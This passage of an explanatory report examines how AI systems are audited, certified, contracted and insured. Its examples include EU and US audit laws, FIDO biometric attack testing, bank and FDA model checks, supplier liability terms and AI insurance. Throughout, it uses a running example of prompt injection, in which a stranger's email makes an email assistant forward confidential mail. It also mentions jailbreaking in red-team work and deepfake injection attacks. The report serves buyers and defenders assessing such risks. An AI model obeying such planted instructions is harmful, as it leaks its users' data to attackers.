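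According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the law would have created a commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, with a minimum level based on legal requirements and an advanced level for safety. Under the final law, the agency instead assesses the organisations that evaluate AI systems, and those organisations propose their own benchmarks and methods. Two approved organisations could therefore follow the rules and still reach different verdicts on the same assistant.

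AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from January 2029 nobody may sell a "covered" audit in California without registering, and that the public will be able to report misconduct. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have banned them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. The final law instead has a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence, which is easier to dispute than a fixed period.

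The word "covered" is an important limit on who must register. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If the agency reads AB 1405 the same way, a firm that red-teams the email assistant for an ordinary customer would not have to register, because no state law requires that test.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California laws and the Illinois law, and MLex (2026) reports that they would prefer a single federal standard. Their support is unsurprising because California requires nothing of them and both already work with outside evaluators. BSA, which represents software companies, objects that California is building an audit system before the technical standards exist. The state of NIST's drafts and the European standards supports that objection. But if governments wait for finished standards before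 training and registering auditors, nobody will be qualified to apply the standards once they are ready. A federal bill introduced in July would require audits of the largest developers and override some state laws, but it has not advanced.

No general law in the EU, Illinois or California currently requires the builder of the email assistant to have an outsider test it by attacking it, although a customer in a regulated industry may have to ask for more.

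### Reading a certificate for the email assistant

Suppose the builder sends a customer the following certificate, issued under a scheme that combines an audit with a product test. The certificate and the scheme are invented.

| Line on the certificate | What the customer has learned | What the customer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "Scope: email assistant, version 4, and its hosting" | Which product the assessors looked at | Whether the scope includes the rented model and the new calendar tool |
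| "Conforms to the Agent Security Standard, 2026" | The builder met a list of requirements that the customer can look up | Whether any of them limits how often attacks may succeed |
| "Operational controls audited, January to June 2026" | The builder mostly followed its own procedures for six months | Whether those procedures would stop an attacker, and what has happened since June |
| "Adversarial testing by an independent laboratory, August 2026" | Someone outside the company attacked the assistant | How many attempts they made, and whether they adapted them to the defences |
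| "No open critical findings" | The builder has dealt with every flaw that someone rated critical | Who rated the flaws, and how many lesser ones remain |
| "Issued by an accredited certification body" | Another organisation checks how the certifier works | Whether the accreditation covers this scheme or only older ones |
| "Valid until September 2027" | When the builder has to renew | Whether the supplier has replaced the model since August |

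The line about critical findings is the easiest to misread. The flaw that lets an email make the assistant forward confidential mail can be rated Critical under Microsoft's severity table but only "high" or "medium" under CVSS. A builder that uses CVSS could leave the flaw unrepaired, and the line would still be true.

The expiry date can also mislead, because it depends on the certifier's schedule. If the supplier replaced the model in October, the August test would be out of date even though the certificate had 11 months left. The audit of the builder's procedures might still be a fair guide.

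The customer can fill most of the gaps by asking for the laboratory's summary, the full statement of scope, the list of open findings with the scale used to rate them, and the date of the last model change. A builder with a good result has little reason to refuse, because none of these reveals a working attack.

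## In which industries is independent testing of models already established?

Companies that buy face recognition software can get results from an accredited outside laboratory that attacks the software and applies a published pass mark, which customers of an email assistant usually cannot get. Banks and medical device makers also have established ways of checking models, but a bank can use its own staff, and a device maker supplies its own evidence to a regulator. Neither check has to include a deliberate attack on the model.

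### Photographs, masks and replayed videos

When someone opens a bank account by phone, they often have to take a selfie, which the app compares with the photo on their identity document. A fraudster could instead hold up a photograph of the victim or wear a mask. These are presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a false or altered face to impersonate another person or to avoid being recognised, for example at a casino door. The defence, called presentation attack detection, is usually another model that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera.

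ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing this defence. According to ISO/IEC (2023), it covers how to measure and report the defence's performance, and it classifies the known types of attack. Testers count two kinds of error: attacks the software accepts and genuine people it rejects. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a supplier's guide, explains that reducing one tends to increase the other, so a buyer needs both figures, measured at the same setting. The 2023 edition added a single measure that combines them, according to ID R&D, another supplier.

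iBeta, an American testing laboratory, groups attacks into levels by the time, skill, equipment and money needed to prepare them. Suppliers often advertise that they passed "Level 2" of the standard, but the levels come from iBeta, not the standard. Level 1 attacks use cheap objects that are easy to make. Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up* reports that iBeta has added a Level 3 for sophisticated, targeted attacks, starting with faces.

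The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops alternatives to passwords, runs its own certification with laboratories it accredits. Its tests also cover how well a system matches people to their records (iBeta, 2022).

### From 150 attempts to a pass or a fail

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets out the test for software that compares a selfie with an identity document. The laboratory recruits 15 people and registers their faces. It then chooses 14 kinds of attack:

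- Six are easy ones that an amateur could prepare within a day, such as a printed photograph or a photo on a phone screen.
- Eight are harder ones that take up to a week, such as a paper mask or a video of the victim played on a tablet.

Both groups can include videos made with cheap deepfake tools. The laboratory prepares each kind of attack for each person, making 210 attacks, and shows each one to the camera ten times. That gives 150 attempts for each kind of attack and 2,100 overall.

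The error rate is the number of accepted attempts divided by the number of attempts. To pass, the software may accept no more than 7% for any one kind of attack, which is 10 out of 150, and no more than 4% overall, which is 84 out of 2,100. The results below are invented:

| Attack | Attempts | Accepted | Error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | Pass |
| Paper mask | 150 | 9 | 6.0% | Pass |
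| Video on a tablet | 150 | 11 | 7.3% | Fail |
| The other 11 kinds | 1,650 | 30, with no more than 5 of any kind | 1.8% | Pass |
| All 14 kinds | 2,100 | 52 | 2.5% | Pass |

This product fails because of the video attack, although its overall rate is well under the limit. It would have passed if it had accepted one fewer video. The supplier can't fix this just by making the software stricter, because the laboratory also checks that the software doesn't reject too many genuine users at the same setting.

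The pass mark is quite lenient. FIDO requires the finished service to stop a user after five tries. An attack that works 10 times in 150 has about a 29% chance of working at least once in five independent tries. For fingerprint readers and face unlock, FIDO's lower certification levels allow 15%, which gives an attacker slightly better than even odds over five tries. FaceTec, a supplier, objected to the same 15% limit when NIST proposed it in draft rules for checking identities remotely.

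Chance also affects the result, since 10 acceptances in 150 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The uncertainty is probably greater, because ten attempts with one mask tend to succeed or fail together. FIDO expects suppliers to aim well below the limit so that they don't fail by chance.

Accuracy figures can hide a system's weakness to deliberate attacks. At the stricter of FIDO's two levels for selfie checks, the software must accept a stranger's own face less than once in 3,000 comparisons. The permitted acceptance rate for any single kind of attack is about 200 times higher. The figure for strangers looks better in marketing, but FIDO warns that it gives no information about an attacker who makes an effort.

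### What the laboratory does not try

The laboratory sends the supplier its recipes and materials well before the test, so the supplier can prepare for those attacks. The test is therefore much less adaptive than the attacks Nasr and colleagues used against language models. However, FIDO requires the laboratory to tailor four of the eight harder attacks to the product's technology, which brings the test somewhat closer to a real attacker's methods.

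FIDO certification doesn't require testing against the most difficult class of attacks, which includes silicone masks, 3D-printed faces and sophisticated deepfakes. FIDO's sample attacks also omit adversarial examples, such as a pattern calculated from the model's parameters and printed on a pair of glasses. A certified product has therefore resisted attacks made with printers and tablets, but may not have been tested against mathematical attacks on the model.

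NIST has run a public test that kept its images secret, which made it harder for suppliers to prepare. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers. Several developers' software was good at detecting printed photos, replayed images and flexible silicone masks. But every algorithm had a high error rate on some other types of attack, even though descriptions of all the attacks were already public. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* adds that combining several algorithms improved the results. The prototypes are now too old to guide a purchase, but anyone can read the results for each one. For a product with FIDO certification, a buyer has to ask the supplier for the laboratory's report, because only the supplier may share it.

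The most serious omission is injected video, in which a fraudster feeds a recording or deepfake into the app in place of the camera's picture. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only presentation attacks, which are made at the camera. FIDO asks the supplier to describe its defences against injection, and the laboratory checks the description without attempting the attack. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports experts' warning that injection is far easier to scale up than presentation attacks, which someone usually has to carry out by hand.

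Biometric systems can now be tested separately for injection attacks. The European specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers these attacks but leaves photographs and masks to the ISO standard, so a buyer needs both results. In February 2026, iProov (2026) announced that an accredited laboratory, Ingenium, had tested its face product against the European specification at the "High" level. NIST's latest identity guidelines also require services to detect injection, and Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative has added this requirement to its certification. An international standard for injection detection is still in development.

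ISO/IEC 30107-3 also excludes overall system security, so a product could reject every mask and still store its customers' selfies in an open database.

### Banks check the model but rarely attack it

Banks have long used models to decide who gets a loan and which payments look suspicious. From 2011, American supervisors' main guidance on checking these models was a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) introduces. They also withdrew separate documents on credit scoring and on models that look for money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

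The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes a practice called "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a bank's model critically and get it changed if necessary. They need relevant expertise, enough independence from the model's developers to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to make changes happen. The experts may work for the bank, so they aren't necessarily independent of the company.

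The testers assess the model's design and data, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it while it is in use. The guidance calls for the same checks on a model the bank has bought, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

The guidance does not mention deliberate attacks on models. Comparing a fraud detector's outputs with outcomes does capture some attacks, because real fraudsters were trying to get past the filter when the bank collected the data, but only tricks that have already been used and that the bank has discovered. A bank's experts could commission an attack test as part of effective challenge, but the guidance does not call for one.

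SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore applies to a bank's fraud detector but not to the bank's generative email assistant. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, supervisors' general expectations for managing risk still apply to the excluded tools, and the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them.

The guidance has limited force even for the models it covers. Supervisors expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

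### Medical devices need a regulator's approval

A company that wants to sell an AI medical device in the United States often has to submit evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. The company normally runs or commissions the tests, and the FDA reviews the results. The FDA can ask for more evidence or keep the device off the market, so its questions carry more weight than a customer's questionnaire.

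The evidence must cover the device's performance and, for many connected devices, conventional cybersecurity. According to Blue Goat Cyber (2026), a firm that sells security services to device makers, Section 524B of the US law on medical devices requires makers of covered devices to address security vulnerabilities, but the FDA's general cybersecurity guidance, updated in February 2026, is not binding.

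The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance from January 2025, is the main document on attacks on the model itself. According to the National Law Review, the threats the guidance names include data poisoning, copying the model, inputs designed to deceive it, and overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Overfitting can happen without an attacker, so the list mixes security with reliability. The guidance was still a draft when Blue Goat Cyber reviewed it in October 2026.

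FDA reviewers are already asking about AI security, ahead of the final version. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in AI-specific security questions, on subjects such as data poisoning. Some of the questions concerned products whose only connection was a single USB port. The increase is a law firm's impression rather than a count, but it suggests that makers increasingly have to consider attacks on their models.

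The FDA does not require machine-learning medical devices to pass a standard attack test. If it asked two makers of tumour-detection software about inputs designed to deceive their models, one might alter thousands of scans and report how often its software missed a tumour, while the other might argue that only hospital staff can send scans to its software. The second answer could be reasonable, but it does not measure robustness, so a hospital could not use the two answers to compare the products.

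### What a general-purpose assistant lacks

Face recognition is easier to test because the software only has to decide whether a live person is in front of the camera and whether that person matches the document. A bank's model and a medical device also have a stated purpose, and SR 26-2 advises extra analysis when a bank uses a model for something else. The email assistant is not limited to one purpose. Its customers may use it to search contracts or rank job applicants, and each new use can cause harm in a new way.

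Biometric laboratories also have an agreed list of attacks. Physical attacks change fairly slowly because attackers have to make objects such as masks, but FIDO still had to add deepfake videos in 2023. German officials and the European Association for Biometrics were studying biometric injection attacks in 2021, and experts were still discussing a minimum list of methods in July 2026. An agreed list of prompt injections would go out of date much faster because an attacker can reword an email in minutes.

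Errors in a face-recognition test are easy to count because the software either accepts a mask or rejects it. Some failures of an AI assistant, such as leaking email, are just as clear, but others depend on an evaluator's opinion.

Finally, someone must be able to refuse a product that fails or was never tested. The FDA can refuse devices, and a bank's experts can refuse models if the bank gives them enough standing. Organisations that check identities remotely can insist on certified software, which gives suppliers a reason to pay for the test. No regulator approves the email assistant before it goes on sale, and if a small customer asks for an attack test, the supplier will probably say that other buyers did not need one.

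The builder could meet most of these conditions by making a narrower claim, for example that an email from a stranger cannot make the assistant send confidential mail outside the company without approval. This claim covers a single task, anyone can count the errors, and a large customer could refuse to buy until an outside laboratory had tested it. The hard part would still be the list of attacks. FIDO's mixture of standard and tailored attacks is a useful starting point, because the standard ones let buyers compare products. For an assistant, though, the laboratory should spend far more of its effort on tailored attacks, and it shouldn't send the builder the attack recipes in advance.

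## What do contracts and insurers promise when a model fails?

A buyer who can't get an independent test result may look to the contract for protection. In their standard contracts, suppliers often promise that a model will be available and that they will pay if someone sues the buyer over copyright. They promise very little about whether the model's answers are right or whether an attacker can control it. Insurance can cover some of the remaining risk, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

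### Three suppliers' standard terms

The builder of the email assistant might rent a model directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or through Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that offers models from several developers.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add to a longer services agreement, for which the table uses the May 2025 version. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, an entry in an archive of company terms, records a replacement dated 1 January 2026, which still excludes indirect losses and limits what a customer can recover to 12 months' payments. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are undated, but ConductAtlas' *Anthropic commercial terms* records a version effective from 17 June 2025. AWS (2026) last updated its customer agreement on 1 June, but its *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which states how well the service should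 run and what AWS owes if it falls short, is dated 4 October 2023.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.9% for large customers who reserve capacity on certain models | No promise | 99.9% a month for Bedrock |
| Accuracy | No warranty | No warranty | No warranty that the service is free of errors |
| Security | Follows a stated set of security measures | "Reasonable care" of confidential information | "Reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content |
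| Claims it will defend | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Usual limit on liability | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees for the service at fault |

All three supply their services "as is". Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a small builder usually has to accept the standard ones.

### When a hijacked assistant counts as available

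A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of outage. AWS calculates availability by dividing the month into five-minute intervals and averaging the share of requests that did not fail in each one.

AWS counts an interval in which the builder sends no requests as fully available. Suppose customers use the email assistant only for eight hours a day on 22 working days, which is 10,560 minutes. If all 43 minutes of outage fall within those hours, the assistant works for only 99.6% of the time people need it, and AWS still meets its target.

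When AWS measures Bedrock's availability, a request fails only if it returns a 500 error code, which signals a fault on the server. The *Amazon SageMaker Service Level Agreement* counts codes 500 and 503, and the *Amazon Machine Learning Language Service Level Agreement* counts any code in the 500s. A wrong summary that arrives without an error code counts as a success, and so does a response that tells the assistant's software to forward the acquisition thread to a stranger. Bedrock's measured availability would not fall even if an attacker hijacked the assistant this way every day for a month.

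The Bedrock agreement excludes even some outages, including those caused by underlying software that leads to "repeated model crashes or an inoperable model". A customer might have expected the agreement to cover mainly these failures.

The compensation is small. A complete outage of one hour lowers the month's availability to 99.86%, which earns a credit of 10% of that month's Bedrock charges in the affected region. A builder that pays $20,000 a month would get $2,000 off future bills if it files a claim on time with logs of the errors. The credit rises to 25% if availability falls below 99%, and to 100% if it falls below 95%, which takes more than 36 hours of outage. The credit is normally the builder's only remedy for unavailability.

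OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers*, as offered in July 2026, also promises speed, with a target for GPT-5.5 of more than 50 tokens a second, 99% of the time. According to OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*, Scale Tier covers only models released before GPT-5.6, while the Reserved Tier sets aside capacity on newer ones. Paying to reserve capacity does not always bring a higher uptime figure. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) gives an uptime target of 99.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which allows 3.6 hours of outage a month.

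### Who defends whom

An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of a legal claim brought by someone else. The suppliers' indemnities cover intellectual property claims, such as a novelist's claim that the model's output copies a book. Microsoft and Google were offering similar protection by late 2023, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic joins the party offers copyright shield to enterprise AI customers*.

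These promises have gaps even for copyright. OpenAI does not extend its output protection to customers who ignored its safety features or used the output in combination with other companies' products. An email assistant constantly combines output with a mail system. Anthropic also excludes combinations, but only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination. AWS protects only the output of listed services. The list of 20 August 2026, as recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), contains Amazon's own models and products, so a builder that rents Claude through Bedrock would have to get that protection elsewhere.

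None of these indemnities covers losses caused by an attacker manipulating the model. Anthropic also requires customers to defend it against outsiders' claims related to their inputs, and the assistant's software submits a stranger's email as an input. If the email caused a leak and the injured client sued Anthropic, the builder could, on a plain reading, have to pay for Anthropic's defence. This duty has exceptions, such as claims that arise from Anthropic's own breach of the agreement, but the 12-month limit on liability does not apply to it. A builder could therefore owe Anthropic far more than Anthropic would owe the builder for an ordinary failure.

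OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar clause for claims related to a customer's application (here, the assistant itself). AWS requires customers to cover third-party claims about their use of its services.

Newer terms cover agents explicitly. OpenAI's current service terms make users responsible for the actions of its autonomous agents, called "dots", and of related features. ConductAtlas dates this change to 30 September 2026. Users must set limits, review what the agents do and take responsibility for payments made on their behalf. The clause has no exception for an agent that followed a stranger's hidden instruction, although a user could argue that such an agent was no longer acting on their behalf.

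Predictive models come with similar warnings. Amazon Connect's Voice ID feature uses machine learning to analyse callers' voices. In its May 2026 service terms, AWS calls the output "probabilistic" and advises customers to have people review it or to combine it with other checks. The customer is responsible for any decision it bases on the result, including one that lets through a fraudster with a cloned voice.

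### How much could the builder recover?

Suppose the forwarded thread costs the builder's customer $5 million, and the builder has paid its model supplier $20,000 a month for a year. The supplier's liability would normally be limited to $240,000. If the leak happened after one month, the limit would be $20,000.

The builder would also have to show that the supplier broke a promise. This is difficult when the contract supplies the model "as is" and disclaims accuracy. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI gave customers a stronger basis for a claim by warranting that the service would match its documentation in all material respects. But if the documentation warned that prompt injection can succeed, a model hijacked that way would arguably still match it.

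Security promises have a similar limit. They apply most easily when someone breaks into the supplier's servers, but in the forwarding attack those servers work normally and the builder's own software sends the mail.

All three suppliers also generally exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, which could be most of the cost of a failed acquisition. The May 2025 OpenAI agreement made exceptions for breaches of its security measures or of confidentiality, but the overall limit still applied to those breaches.

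The builder's contract may also limit how much the customer can recover. If the customer pays $30 a month for each of 50 employees and the contract limits liability to 12 months of fees, it can recover at most $18,000. A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for a higher limit for data breaches. It should check that the contract's definition of a breach includes data the assistant sends out by itself, since this can happen without a break-in.

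Contracts can also make testing risky. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbade customers from bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations", and a customer that did so lost its protection against claims for indirect losses. A red team that jailbreaks a rented model may break this rule, so the builder should get the supplier's written permission first.

### What ordinary insurance covers

Several kinds of business insurance might respond to a failure of the email assistant, depending on what went wrong and who suffered the loss.

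| Policy | What it typically covers | Difficulty with an AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Investigating a breach, notifying people, restoring systems and defending claims | The assistant had permission to read and send the mail |
| Professional liability for technology companies | Customers' claims that a product or service failed | The policy may exclude AI |
| Crime | Theft and some payment fraud | The wording may require that someone deceived an employee |
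| General liability | Injury, property damage and some claims such as defamation | It rarely covers stolen data |

Cyber policies often pay only after a security failure or unauthorised access. An insurer could argue that hijacking an assistant is neither, because nobody broke in. The customer could reply that the attacker had no authority to give the assistant instructions. Clearer wording avoids this dispute. In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition began offering a policy addition that covers security failures caused by AI.

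Other insurers have moved to exclude AI claims. In 2025, W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted what it called an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability. It removes cover for claims that arise from the use, development or deployment of AI. A builder whose policy has this exclusion could lose cover for claims about its main product.

Verisk, which writes standard wordings for many American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. They would affect a claim over a chatbot that defames someone, but probably not one over a bank's fraud detector. Insurers can choose whether to use the exclusions, so two companies with similar policies may have different cover, and each has to check its own policy at every renewal.

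### Policies written for model failure

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, a company that assesses AI models, launched a policy in 2025 with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy pays legal costs and damages if someone sues a company over harm from an AI tool that performed worse than expected.

Before offering cover, Armilla assesses the model to estimate how well it works and how likely it is to get worse. At launch it gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A mistake alone does not trigger payment, because even a model that performs as expected makes some. The insurers said they would turn away systems they thought too likely to fail.

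This kind of trigger works better for gradual decline than for an attack. If the email assistant handles 100,000 messages and gets 95% of them right, one hijacked message reduces its accuracy to 94.999%. A policy that paid only when average accuracy fell would insure the assistant's reliability but not its robustness, because the $5 million leak would count as an ordinary mistake. Armilla's description dates from 2025, so a buyer should check whether the current wording covers deliberate manipulation and whether cover continues when the supplier replaces the model.

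The German company Munich Re has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. A builder promises its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re covers what the builder owes if the model falls short. This could work well for a fraud detector. The builder might promise that the detector will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and the bank can count the ones it missed once victims complain. Unless the contract excludes attacks, a missed payment would count against the promise whether the model missed it by accident or because a fraudster had learned how to get past it.

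AIUC links its insurance to certification under its own AIUC-1 standard, which includes test attacks on the agent. All three companies describe their assessments as rigorous, but they are selling insurance, so their descriptions are not independent evidence that the assessments find serious flaws.

### Can insurers force better testing?

Unlike certifiers, insurers lose money when a product they insure fails, which gives them a reason to test it. They can charge more for a badly protected assistant or refuse to insure it. They also see claims that companies would rather keep private, so an insurer with hundreds of AI customers could learn which failures are expensive.

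Cyber insurance provides a precedent. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, which means users need something besides a password to log in. A company that falsely claimed to use it risked losing its cover.

Insurers had many ransomware claims to learn from, but they have few involving hijacked agents. If an insurer has covered 300 assistants for a year without a claim, the true claim rate could still be as high as 1% a year, by the same calculation as for 300 failed attacks. For a policy that pays $5 million, the expected cost could be anywhere from almost nothing to $50,000 a year. By the time the insurer has more data, suppliers will have replaced the models, and attackers will have better models too.

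Testing can't fully replace claims data. A red team can estimate how often an attack works, but the insurer also needs to know how many criminals will try it and how much each success will cost.

Shared models create a different problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 builders, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in any year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year, costing $10 million, and would see more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose all the builders rent the same model, and one attack works on every product. The insurer then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but an insurer whose premiums cover that average could go bankrupt after a single attack.

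Insuring builders that use different models would reduce this risk but not remove it, because an attack that breaks one model can also work on others. An insurer can protect itself by setting low payment limits or excluding events that affect many customers at once. Either measure leaves builders with less cover when their supplier is least likely to help them.

Insurers will therefore probably improve some kinds of security more than others. They can cheaply check whether ordinary code holds outgoing mail for approval, whether the assistant keeps logs and whether its database has a password, as they did for multi-factor authentication. They have less reason to pay for weeks of adaptive attacks on every new version of a model, especially when a small builder's premium would not cover the cost. An insurer that wants to grow quickly may also accept weak tests while claims are rare, and learn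 that they were inadequate only after a large loss.
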